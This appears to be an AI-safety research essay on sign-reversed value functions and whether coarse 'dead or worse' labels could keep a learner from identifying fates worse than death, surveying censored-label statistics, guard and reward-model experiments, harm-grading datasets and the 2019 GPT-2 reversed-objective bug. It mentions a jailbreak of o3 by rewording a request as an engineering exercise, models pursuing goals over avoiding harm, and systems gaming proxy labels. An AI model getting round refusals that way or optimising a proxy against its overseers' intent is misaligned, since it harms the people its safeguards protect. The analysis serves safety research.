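This argument doesn't undermine science, even though any theory has a needlessly complicated equivalent that makes the same predictions. The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can distinguish the two theories, but physicists can use either one to make predictions. Two accounts of what someone wants can also make identical predictions, but a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

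### Where the sign comes from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. The uncontroversial assumption that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't is enough to settle the overall sign of the value function.

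The sign can also be wrong for only part of a person's life. A commenter on the follow-up post gives the example of an AI that sees someone drink coffee every morning and correctly concludes that they would rather not need it. By similar reasoning, the AI might conclude that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since anyone who tried it would act as if they wanted more. Assuming that people are mostly rational permits both conclusions, so the AI needs further assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

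An explicit label such as "this is bad" supplies the sign directly. Labelling is behaviour too, however, and the theorem allows for a person who calls everything by its opposite. Developers exclude that possibility when they write code that turns "bad" into a low score. This makes the theorem less alarming in practice but gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry, because a system could learn from billions of examples and still depend on one convention in the code for the direction of its goal. Developers could easily catch an error in that convention with a few test cases, provided they ran them before the system could do any harm.

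Looking inside the person or machine might also reveal the sign of the value function. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this situation the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. Suppose she calls. If she judged her chances from the cards and thought she would probably win, she wants the money, but if she judged them from Bob's confident manner and thought she would probably lose, she wants to flatter him. An observer could tell these motives apart from her algorithm, though not from her action alone, but only by knowing what the algorithm's parts represent. That is hard to work out in a program and much harder in a brain.

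Later researchers have mostly accepted the theorem and looked for extra information to get round it. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples paired with the rewards people were actually pursuing. The model needs no theory of how people plan, and it did well on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were poor. If the people in the examples always did the opposite of what they wanted, the method could learn that too. But it needs examples labelled with the correct rewards, which nobody has for human values as a whole, and the behaviour has to be of the same kind in training and in use.

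The other approach is to assume more about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. An observer who knows only that this person's mistakes become negligible on average can work out the preferred action in each situation, but nothing general about how the other actions compare. That would leave the worst outcomes unknown. The usual exponential formula gives guarantees about the whole reward because it assumes that people make worse mistakes less often. But Schwarzer and colleagues describe a result by Skalse and Abate that a wrong assumption about how people plan almost always produces a wrong reward. More data of the same kind won't correct the error. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce identical records of a person but call for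 different actions, any method that uses only the records must fail at least half the time in one of them.

### Short descriptions and likely events

A short path from V to −V does not make a reversal likely. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) gives a theorem that seems to connect the two: P(x) = 2^(−K(x) + O(1)), where P(x) is the probability that a computer running a random program outputs x, and O(1) is a bounded error. By this rule, −V would be almost as probable as V. But V itself would be extremely improbable if it took a billion bits to describe, and no developer makes an AI by running random programs. Training pushes a system towards particular behaviour, and a system acting on V would behave very differently from one acting on −V.

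Simplicity and probability are less closely connected in more realistic processes. In studies of RNA molecules with random genetic sequences, for example, complex shapes are rare, as the theorem would suggest, but simple ones are not always common. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports many simple patterns with low probability. These can occur because description length sets only an upper limit on an outcome's probability in such processes.

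The probability of a reversal depends on what could cause it. In a program that fills a gigabyte of memory, or 8 billion bits, a single bit might set the sign of the goal. If a cosmic ray flips one bit at random, the chance that it flips the sign is 1 in 8 billion. If programmers rewrite the code around that sign every week, a reversal is far more likely, although the distance from V to −V is the same. Tests lower the chance that the mistake survives. Description length can show that one small mistake could reverse the goal, but estimating how often people make that mistake requires evidence from real training runs.

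## What coarse and noisy labels can hide from a learner

A designer who cannot rule out a reversed goal could try to keep the system from learning which outcomes are worst. At the end of his page, Yudkowsky imagines a task-directed AI that learns from examples labelled by people who give the same "bad" label to every case that is "dead or worse", including death and torture. He writes that his argument against learning human values "might not apply" to such a system, since its labels don't single out the worst outcome.

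Bad fates short of death would also share a label. The system's job would be to identify them among a plan's consequences and describe them to its operators.

Yudkowsky thinks that even this much would move a design substantially further from outcomes worse than extinction. But he warns of "subtleties" that might still let a simple fault lead the system to identify the true V and store it where it steers what the system pursues. He doesn't give an example, but statistical theory suggests several, because researchers have long studied what a learner can reconstruct from labels that leave something out.

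### Clipping the bottom of the scale

Someone who labels cases this way is in effect using a clipped value function, which gives the same value to everything below a chosen level. If that level is extinction, which has value 0 here, the clipped function is max(V, 0), the larger of V and 0.

| Outcome | V | Clipped V | V reversed | Clipped V reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
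| Ordinary life | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting torture | −100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the clipped function is reversed, extinction and torture both score 0, so the system has no reason to prefer either. It would probably do whichever takes less effort, and killing everyone is presumably easier than keeping them alive in agony for a very long time.

Clipping also makes torture useless as a threat. In the earlier example, the system refused when another agent threatened extinction but gave in when it threatened torture. With the clipped function, refusing costs an expected 1 point in both cases and giving in costs 2, so the system refuses both times. (The price is that the system sees nothing to gain from sparing people a fate worse than death.)

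The tie probably won't survive training, however, because a trained model only approximates its labels and rarely gives two cases with the same label exactly the same score. Suppose a model scores extinction at −0.01 and torture at −0.03. If the signs are reversed, torture scores 0.02 higher than extinction, and a system that maximises its score will choose torture if nothing else differs. Clipping still helps, because a small difference in the resources each outcome requires could outweigh a lead of 0.02 but could hardly outweigh a lead of 100.

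If the model's errors are unrelated to how bad an outcome is, they favour torture only by chance. It would be more worrying if the scores kept falling as outcomes got worse, even though the labels stayed the same. We need experiments, rather than theory, to settle whether a trained network would do this.

### What a shared label conceals

A shared label can hide a difference completely. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, imagine merging two collections of labelled photographs. Some container ships are labelled "container ship" and others only "cargo ship". Bulk carriers are cargo ships too, but none are labelled "bulk carrier". If several types go unnamed in this way, a learner can at most work out from the labels the total probability that a photograph shows one of them, not how to divide that total between the types.

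The same is true if the label is "bad" instead of "cargo ship" and the unnamed types are extinction and torture. A learner can then use the labels to estimate the probability that a case is bad, but not to tell which kind of bad it is.

Naming only some of the types has a different effect. When a ship is labelled just "cargo ship", standard training doesn't penalize the classifier for how it divides its probability between the types. Only container ships ever get their own label, so they end up with nearly all the probability, and the classifier calls a bulk carrier a container ship. Similarly, if labellers sometimes wrote "extinction" but never "torture", an ordinary classifier would probably label torture as extinction, which would suit Yudkowsky's purpose.

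A better learner can detect that the labels omit a type. Mohammad and Younis's method, Arbor, adds a placeholder for any type that no label names. In tests on photographs of cars, birds and aircraft, it assigned 76–85% of the images of unnamed types to the right broad group instead of to a named type. Seven standard classifiers did so for at most 17%. Such a learner could detect that "bad" covers something other than extinction, but it couldn't learn from the labels that the other thing was worse.

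Label counts alone don't show how much detail the labels leave out. Suppose that 30 of 100 terrible cases are labelled "extinction" and the other 70 only "bad". The counts would be the same whether all 100 were extinctions and the labellers named extinction 30% of the time, or only 30 were extinctions and the labellers named it every time.

Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels*, define a general condition for when coarse labels keep enough information. They start with two rival accounts of how probable each fine label is. The total variation distance (TV) between the accounts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if one is certain of something that the other rules out. The labellers then merge some of the labels, which can only bring the accounts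 closer together. A way of merging labels is α-information preserving if, for every pair of accounts D¹ and D²,

TV(D¹ after merging, D² after merging) ≥ α · TV(D¹, D²),

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Suppose one account assigns probability 1 to the label "death" for a case, and the other assigns probability 1 to "worse than death". The distance between them is 1. If both labels become "bad", the two accounts predict the same label and the distance falls to 0. No α above 0 then satisfies the condition, and a learner can't tell which account is right, however many of these labels it sees.

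But Fotakis and colleagues prove that if α is above 0, a learner with enough coarse labels can work out almost anything it could work out efficiently from fine ones. In their example, an expert on dogs names the breed of every dog but labels all cats "cat", while an expert on cats does the reverse. If each expert labels half the pictures, α is 1/2, because every animal has an even chance of getting its precise label.

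This is a problem for coarse labelling, because a few people who ignore the instructions are enough to bring α above 0. If one labeller in a hundred keeps writing "worse than death" where it applies, α is at least 0.01. The number of labels that the method of Fotakis and colleagues needs grows with 1/α², so this learner would need up to 2,500 times as many as one with an α of 1/2. The protection then depends on a shortage of data, which we can't count on in a large AI project.

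### Labels as cut-off reports

So far the fine labels have been separate categories, like breeds of dog. Outcomes that people care about also lie on a scale, and a learner can sometimes extend that scale beyond its labels.

Suppose bad outcomes have a severity from 0 to 10, and each unit of severity lowers the true value by 1. This scale is separate from the table of four outcomes. Death has a severity of 3. Labellers report the true value down to −3, and give −3 to everything worse. A learner sees one label for each whole-number severity from 0 to 10.

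| Severity | True value | Label | Flexible fit to the labels | Straight line through the labels | Tobit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1.7 | −2 |
| 3 (death) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −2.0 | −3 |
| 6 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −2.7 | −6 |
| 10 | −10 | −3 | −3 | −3.6 | −10 |

A flexible learner trained to match the labels reproduces them. Its values fall to −3 at death and stay there for every worse outcome, so reversing them leaves all these outcomes tied, as in the clipped example.

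The economist James Tobin developed the Tobit model in 1958 to study what households spend on durable goods. Many households spend nothing, and spending can't go below zero however little a household wants to buy. Tobin treated the reported figure as a cut-off version of a hidden quantity that could go lower. Applied to the labels, his model fits a straight line to the hidden value. Where a label is above −3, the fit depends on how well the line predicts that exact number. Where a label is −3, the fit depends only on how probable the line makes a hidden value of −3 or lower. A line that falls by 1 per unit of severity fits all the labels, so the model predicts −10 at severity 10. If that prediction became the system's goal, a reversed system would seek the worst outcome on the scale, even though no label distinguished that outcome from death.

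The model's −10 depends on the assumption that the line stays straight. If people thought nothing was worse than death, the true values would level off at −3, but the labels would be the same.

Even a learner that treats every label as accurate can identify the worst outcome if it is too simple. The ordinary best-fitting straight line through the eleven labels can't bend at −3, so it keeps sloping downwards and predicts −3.6 at severity 10. That is far from the true value, but it is still the lowest prediction, so a reversed system would choose that outcome.

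A goal such as "learn what people really value" favours the cut-off reading, because it treats the labels as evidence of underlying values. A capable system with that goal would presumably look for an explanation of why the labels stop at −3. It might have data showing that people often write about fates worse than death, or even have the instructions that told the labellers to merge them. The best explanation would then be that the labellers have stronger feelings than they reported. This seems a likely example of the trouble Yudkowsky had in mind, and it could arise even if the learning worked as intended.

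Having the system pursue the label itself, instead of whatever lies behind it, has its own dangers. Soares worried that such a system might make cheap dolls that proclaim their happiness.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't avoid the choice by making no assumptions. Treating people's reports of their values as exact is also an assumption, and it is false for coarse labels. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) don't expect any model of human behaviour to be entirely right, but they describe several efforts to make these models more realistic. For instance, some researchers have replaced the usual assumption that people discount the future at a constant rate. Such progress is normally welcome. Here, a more realistic model of the labellers would recognise the cut-off.

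### When noise reveals distance

Human labels also contain mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters. Suppose people comparing two outcomes press the wrong button 12% of the time, whatever the outcomes are. They will choose extinction over torture in 88% of comparisons, and flourishing over ordinary life in 88% as well. With random mistakes like these, a learner needs more comparisons to find the order of the outcomes, and the mistakes don't show how far apart two outcomes are.

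In the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given earlier for choices between x and y, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. A learner can therefore use the rate of mistakes to infer how far apart the options are. If β is 1, an 88% preference rate implies a gap of about 2, because 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) is about 0.88, and a rate of 99.3% implies a gap of about 5. If everyone always made the same choice, the learner would know which option was better, but not whether the gap was 20 or 20,000.

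Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove this for sequences of actions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They suppose a learner has unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour and knows how noisy those comparisons are. If the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, the comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen. Without mistakes, the comparisons determine the reward up to a choice of scale at most, and in some settings little more than the order of the stretches. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error wouldn't reveal how far apart the rewards are.

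A learner may be able to tell from the data which kind of error the labels contain. Suppose people prefer x to y 88% of the time and y to z 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between x and z is about 4, so they should prefer x to z about 98% of the time. If they are just pressing the wrong button 12% of the time, the figure will still be 88%.

This means that developers can't hide the difference between extinction and torture just by never asking labellers to compare the two. With the earlier β of 0.1 and the values in the table of four outcomes, people prefer flourishing to extinction 73% of the time and flourishing to torture 99.998% of the time. A learner that saw only those two comparisons could infer that torture was much worse than extinction. To prevent that inference, labellers would have to treat torture as no worse than extinction in every comparison, including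 ones where the right answer is obvious.

Choices between gambles can reveal how far apart outcomes are in value even if the person choosing never makes mistakes, as Skalse and colleagues also show. Suppose someone would choose a gamble between ordinary life and lasting torture over certain extinction, but only if the chance of torture was below about 1%. If extinction is 0 and ordinary life is 1, that person values torture at about −100. A developer who asked people about risky medical treatments, for example, might collect a lot of this information without meaning to.

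Noise added before a cut-off can preserve some information about severity. In the severity example, suppose each labeller's opinion differs from the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off at −3 is applied afterwards. An outcome of severity 4 has a true value of −4, but about 16% of its labels will be above −3. At severity 5, the share is about 2%. The share of labels above the cut-off therefore depends on how far below it the true value lies.

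Chen, Dahl and Khan, in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of a Censored Location-Scale Regression Model*, prove that a learner can use this to recover values below a cut-off without assuming a straight line. They were interested in questions such as how long people would stay on unemployment insurance if the maximum period were longer. The learner first studies the errors in mild cases, where it can see most of the labels. Suppose it finds that a tenth of the labels are more than 1.28 above the middle one. At severity 4, a tenth of the labels are above −2.72, so the middle opinion must be −2.72 − 1.28 = −4, even though the learner never sees a label below −3. The full method uses at least two such percentiles, because the errors may be larger for some cases than for others.

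The theorem applies only if the errors have the same shape in every case, apart from their size, and the middle opinion reaches the cut-off in at least some cases. Chen and colleagues show that if the middle opinion is below the cut-off in every case, the learner can't recover it in any of them. Designers can't make much use of that exception, because a system trained only on fates worse than death would learn nothing about what to aim for.

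The limited size of real datasets gives better protection. At severity 10, only about one label in 800 billion would escape the cut-off, so a real dataset would almost certainly contain none. The learner could use labels that escape the cut-off to rank fates close to death in severity, but it would have to guess about the very worst.

Disagreement between labellers can have the same effect as error. *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of Fotakis and colleagues and studies when coarse labels make an average impossible to recover. The hidden values follow a bell curve with a known spread, and the learner sees only which region each value falls in, as when a rating of 4.7 appears as 5. The regions must be convex, which roughly means they have no dents or holes. The paper proves that the average is impossible to recover only if nearly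 all the regions are "slabs", which stretch endlessly both ways along a shared direction.

Suppose each outcome has two hidden scores, one for how many people survive and one for how much the survivors suffer. If the labels depend only on survival, each label covers a slab, in this case a strip that contains every possible level of suffering, so no number of labels will reveal the average suffering. But "dead or worse" on a single scale from good to bad is not a slab, because it stops at death in one direction and goes on forever only in the other.

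So a learner could recover the average opinion of an outcome from only the share of people who call it "dead or worse". Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 1. If 16% of labellers think the outcome is better than death, the average opinion is about 1 below death, and if 2.3% do, it is about 2 below. If none of 1,000 labellers do, the learner can infer only that the average is probably at least 2.7 below, assuming that opinions really follow a bell curve. Labels could reveal quite a lot about severe illnesses that people disagree about, but much less about lasting torture, because nearly everyone would give it the same label.

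Kalavasis and colleagues also give the first efficient method for recovering the average when the regions are convex and preserve enough information. The number of labels it needs grows as 1/α⁴, so halving α requires 16 times as many labels. Fotakis and colleagues had shown that the problem can be computationally intractable if the regions aren't convex. Developers could hardly exploit this, because they would have to label torture the same as some mild disappointment but differently from death, and such labels would be useless for teaching anything.

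A simpler precaution would be to combine the labels for each case by majority vote before training. An outcome that 84% of people call "dead or worse" and one that 98% do would then both be labeled "bad". Developers would lose information about how much people disagree, but this is partly intended, because a learner could use that information to infer which outcome is worse.

### What behaviour leaves open

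People who never make mistakes may reveal very little about what they dread. Suppose a driver can stay on the road, go over a cliff or go into a river, and always stays on the road. If the road is worth 1, the cliff could be worth 0 and the river −100, or the other way round, and the driver would behave the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that optimal behaviour determines a reward only up to changes that leave the best actions the same. Situations the person never enters could therefore have almost any value that doesn't make them worth entering.

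For most purposes this doesn't matter, because every reward that fits the driver's behaviour recommends the road. But two rewards that agree about the best action needn't agree about the worst. If the learner's reward were reversed, one version would send the car over the cliff and the other into the river. A system can therefore learn what is best without learning what is worst. Its idea of the worst would then depend on how it filled the gap, which might or might not be harmless.

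Real drivers do make mistakes. If their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, a learner can use them to work out how much worse one action is than another, but may still be unable to tell how bad each possible result of an action is. Suppose an operation leads to death half the time and to lasting pain the other half. Its average value is −5 if death is worth −4 and pain −6, but also if death is worth −10 and pain 0. If the patient never faces the two results separately, a learner can't tell from the patient's choices which is worse.

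Suppose the system later encounters an operation that causes pain 90% of the time and death 10% of the time. The operation scores −5.8 under the first pair of values and only −1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities change like this, a reward that fitted all the old behaviour can give essentially any rating to the affected actions. A system that doesn't know how bad an outcome is may cause it by mistake, even if its values are never reversed.

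All these results about behaviour and comparisons describe what a learner could recover from unlimited data if its model of people were right. Real learners have limited data and less accurate models, so they will often recover less. They may also have several kinds of data, and Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources which leave different things undetermined always leave less undetermined together than either does alone.

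That makes coarse labels hard to rely on in a system that has already learned from human text. If the system's goal is to produce outcomes people would label "good" and avoid those they would label "bad", its other knowledge needn't change how it rates death and torture. If its goal is to satisfy the values behind the labels, it can infer the missing part of V from that text.

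## Experiments with coarse labels, and the labels developers use

Researchers have tested what neural networks do with distinctions that their labels leave out. These experiments used ordinary data, and none dealt with fates worse than death. The most direct one used small photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Ten classes from five labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, dogs and ships. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the classes into five pairs, so that airplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships another. They trained a common image-recognition network, ResNet-18, until it gave every training picture the right label. Then they checked whether it still distinguished airplanes from dogs.

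Earlier work gave good reason to expect that it wouldn't. Such a network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes a score for each label from that list. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that if training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes, the representations of all training pictures with the same label shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If collapse were complete, pictures of an airplane and a dog with the same label would have identical representations, so nobody could tell them apart from the representations alone.

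Yang and colleagues found an incomplete collapse. The representations formed five tight clusters, each containing two smaller ones that matched the original classes. To measure the match, the researchers used a standard clustering program to split each of the five clusters in two without access to the original labels. They then trained a simple classifier on the same representations, using the ten resulting groups as labels. On new pictures, it identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten original labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training pictures, so longer training doesn't seem to erase them.

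The distinction survives because the network learns from the pictures as well as the labels, and dogs look more like other dogs than like airplanes. Early in training, the representations clustered by original class, and the shared labels pulled the pairs together only later. Yang and colleagues also proved, for a much simpler network and under fairly strict conditions, that training keeps two kinds of input apart even if they share a label.

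The effect depends on the network and on the classes. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, another standard design. It was also weaker when the merged classes had similar meanings. In a larger collection with natural groups of five classes, the network mixed up bicycles and motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, and it mixed up crabs and lobsters. Extinction and lasting torture both belong to a natural group of terrible things, but a capable network would probably keep them apart too, because everyone is dead in one and alive in the other.

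Giving extinction and torture the same label is therefore unlikely to erase the difference from the system. But the clusters that Yang and colleagues recovered had no names, so the researchers tried every way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best result. Similarly, separate clusters for extinction and torture would show that the two differ, but not which is worse. The network's scores for the two would also be nearly the same. Reversing the scores of the photograph network would make it avoid the right label for airplanes and dogs, but would not make it favor airplanes in particular.

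### Adding a few precise labels

An earlier experiment on the same photographs seems to contradict this one. Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2019), in *Learning from Indirect Observations*, sorted the ten classes into four groups: large vehicles, small vehicles, wild animals and domestic animals. Their ResNet-18 had to give a probability for each of the ten classes, but it was trained only to make the probabilities within the right group add up to nearly 1. With group labels alone, it identified the class correctly 38.72% of the time. A classifier that always found the right group and then guessed within it would get 40%, so this result gives no evidence that the network could tell apart the classes within a group.

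Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because group labels have the same gap as the label "cargo ship" in the earlier example. The two results are compatible, since a network can store a distinction without using it in its answers. Yang and colleagues looked for clusters inside the network and named them themselves. Zhang and colleagues scored the network's own answers, and their groups also contained more similar classes.

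When Zhang and colleagues added the exact class for just 10,000 pictures, accuracy rose substantially to 90.05%, compared with 93.10% for a network given the exact class for every picture. Their comparison doesn't include a network trained on the 10,000 exact labels alone, so it's unclear how much the group labels contributed.

Accuracy was almost as high without any exact labels. A "complementary" label names one class that a picture does not belong to, such as "not a cat". Complementary labels alone gave 67.25% accuracy, and combining them with group labels gave 88.43%. This fits what Skalse and colleagues proved about combining two kinds of data, and it is a problem for a designer who relies on coarse labels. Even if labellers call every terrible case "bad", as instructed, a remark elsewhere in the data, such as "at least nobody was tortured", could reveal part of what the label hides.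 The system would still have learned only to recognise torture, not to rank it below death.

### Whether scores follow severity

Guard models check requests to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, for harmful content. They can be used to test whether a network rates worse cases as worse even when they share a label with milder ones. Many guards learn from only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and the probability that a guard assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score.

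*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines a severity scale for 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm and invasion of privacy. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful. For a question about how to build a bomb, a general discussion is low on the scale and practical instructions with encouragement are at the top. Experts graded 988 answers on this scale, and the researchers compared the grades with the probability of "unsafe" that the guards gave each answer. The two were only weakly correlated, and the guards tended to be overconfident about the milder answers.

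This is the best evidence so far that coarse labels can do what Yudkowsky hoped. A reversed guard of this kind would score unsafe answers above safe ones, but would score the worst of them little higher than the rest. However, a system that searched hard for the highest score might exploit even a weak correlation. Probabilities near 1 also hide differences in the underlying scores from which the guard computes them. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look almost the same, but the underlying scores are about 6.9 and 11.5. The severity scale is also a poor stand-in for V, because it depends largely on how detailed, practical and approving an answer is.

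Other guards follow severity more closely. *SEA-Guard* (2026) compares guards' scores with human ratings, from 0 to 1, of content involving Southeast Asian cultures. Three widely used guards (Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma) gave heavily overlapping scores to content that people considered safe, sensitive and harmful. The paper's own guards separated these levels better, though all the guards had trouble with sensitive content. So nothing about guards in general seems to keep severity out of their scores.

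Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of shared labels, so they have more opportunity to rank bad answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and some of the models have about 256,000 tokens. Sorting the scores gives each model's best and worst answer. This applies the simple search for the minimum described earlier to a real, though very limited, value function.

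The smallest of the ten models scored "LOVE" at about 4.6 and "rape" at about −9.6, and it scored words for murder and massacre almost as low. Racial slurs and, for no obvious reason, "pathologist" were also among its lowest-scoring words. Across the models, Christian and colleagues found that words for some groups of people scored unfairly low, possibly because training against hateful answers had led the models to give low scores to any mention of those groups. A system that pursued the reverse of such a reward model would seek a mixture of things, only some of which people dread.

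The reward models also distinguished less finely between low-scoring answers than between high-scoring ones. This looks a little like clipping, although nobody had told the labellers to merge the worst cases. It may have happened because the training data contain few comparisons between two terrible answers. If so, developers could change the pattern by collecting more of those comparisons.

In *ManagerBench* (2025), a test in which a language model must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding harm, models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people considered more severe, though many still did badly in the severe ones. These models learned from huge amounts of text and several kinds of training, so the result can't show what they would learn from coarse labels alone.

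### The grades developers use

OpenAI used to train its chat models to either comply with or refuse each request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method that replaced this in GPT-5, which evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request. They explain that the old approach was brittle. An earlier model, o3, refused a plainly worded question about how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but gave full details when the same question was worded like an engineering exercise.

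During training, each answer gets a safety score s between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a mild violation gets something in between. The answer also gets a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

An answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 would get 0.8 if it were completely safe, 0.4 if a mild violation reduced s to 0.5, and 0 if the violation were severe.

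This reward is more finely graded than a yes-or-no label, but it cannot fall below 0. Instructions for a small explosive and instructions for a weapon that could kill millions would both earn 0 if both were severe violations. If an error reversed the whole reward, the highest possible score would be 0, and either a useless answer or a dangerous one could earn it. Reversing only the safety score would be more dangerous, because h × (1 − s) rewards helpful answers to harmful requests. Even then, all severe violations would get the same safety score.

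Yuan and colleagues use a separate four-level scale (negligible, low, moderate and high harm) to evaluate models after training. On questions that carried a biological risk, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from the GPT-5 version they tested were graded moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. A language model assigned these grades. It was told to consider how severe and how likely the harm was, but was given almost no guidance on what makes one harm worse than another, so it must have relied largely on what it already knew. This suggests that developers can get severity grades without teaching a model to rank harms, so the protection from coarse human labels looks fragile.

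Finer labels can also improve guards. For *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1.5 million examples labeled on five levels from safe to unsafe. They trained guards in several ways, and going from two labels to five improved detection of unsafe content the most.

However, their levels for requests and answers depend mainly on how far three existing guards agreed about each example, not on its severity. The top level means that all three classified the example as unsafe, so a request for help with shoplifting and one for help with mass murder could both receive it. The extra levels probably helped the new guards by showing which cases are borderline.

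Wang and colleagues also compared their guard's scores, which run from 0 to 100, with human judgement. When two examples were at least 50 points apart, people agreed with the guard about which was riskier 96.6% of the time. When the gap was under 5 points, they agreed 34.4% of the time, disagreed 28.1% of the time and saw no difference in the rest. A small difference in score was therefore weak evidence of which example was riskier. If the same is true of cases that share a "bad" label, a reversed system that followed such differences would choose between them almost at random.

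Published datasets vary a lot in how they grade harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides 265,000 questions and answers with labels for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. *Aegis2.0* (2025) has a middle label, "needs caution", which was the majority choice for 3,840 of its 29,048 human-labelled examples. Its developers counted those examples as safe when they trained their guards. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 to test models that handle both images and text. Four of the six earlier tests it lists for comparison don't grade the severity of harm.

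| Source | Purpose of the grades | Grades | What the worst grade covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aegis2.0* | Training guards | Three, reduced to two for training | Everything unsafe |
| Ji and colleagues | Training guards and chat models | Three levels of harm | "Severe" harm |
| Yin and colleagues | Training and testing guards | Safe, plus four levels of harm | The most practical, approving or far-reaching answers |
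| Yuan and colleagues | Rewarding a chat model | A continuous score from 0 to 1 | Severe or definite violations |
| Wang and colleagues | Training and testing guards | Five levels | For requests and answers, anything all three guards call unsafe |
| Shi and colleagues | Testing models | 0 to 10, in four bands | Lethal or catastrophic outcomes |

Developers seem to be moving away from plain "safe" and "unsafe" labels. But most of the new grades divide the range between harmless and seriously harmful, and the worst grade still covers very different harms. Shi and colleagues come closest to a "dead or worse" label. Their top band, 7 to 10, covers lethal or catastrophic outcomes, although the numbers within it allow further ranking. The next band, 4 to 6, covers irreversible but non-lethal harm. Read literally, that includes torture that leaves its victims alive, so a system that learned this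 scale might rank torture as less bad than death. If its values were reversed, it would prefer killing people to torturing them.

### Why developers want finer labels

The reasons for grading harm are mostly practical. Yin and colleagues point out that platforms serve different users, and a platform can't use a single "unsafe" label to decide which answers are bad enough to block under its own rules. They also found that training on severity levels made their guard better at detecting harm. OpenAI was mainly concerned with questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, where a general answer is fine but a detailed one is not. These needs will probably grow as models improve, since more capable models can give more dangerous details.

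None of this requires anyone to grade fates worse than death. A company has little commercial reason to ask labellers whether lasting torture is worse than extinction, but if it already grades other harms by severity, it could easily start grading these too, and it has no commercial reason to keep them under one label. Developers who wanted the protection of coarse labels would have to choose them deliberately, and might have to accept a less accurate guard.

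Collecting graded examples can mean building a system trained to produce the worst grade. Ordinary chat models refuse to write very harmful answers, so Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate language model for each of their four harmful levels, including one trained to write answers as harmful as the scale allowed. A few hundred examples per level were enough. The model was small and the purpose was to improve a guard, but the researchers needed a description of the worst level before they could train a model to produce it.

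Comparisons are a bigger problem for the coarse-label idea than severity grades are, because people can compare any two bad answers, however bad both are. HH-RLHF is a public collection of about 160,000 human judgements on chatbot answers. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), the dataset's developers collected the harmlessness part by prompting models for potentially harmful answers and having people select the more harmful one. Those people were ranking bad answers against worse ones, and a shared "bad" label leaves that ranking out. Developers who want a harmless model need it to prefer the less harmful answer, so they have to reverse these choices before training.

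## Reported cases of reversed objectives

Code that turns "more harmful" into a preference for "less harmful" has to get the direction right. In 2019, a mistake in OpenAI's training code reversed an objective, and a language model learned to write what people had rejected. People who worry about such reversals often cite this case because it happened by accident at a leading AI company.

### The 2019 accident

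Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report the error near the end of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue book passages cheerfully. For each passage, the model wrote four continuations and a labeller chose the most positive and happy one. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a reward model. GPT-2 then wrote two million more continuations, each 24 tokens long, and the training program adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

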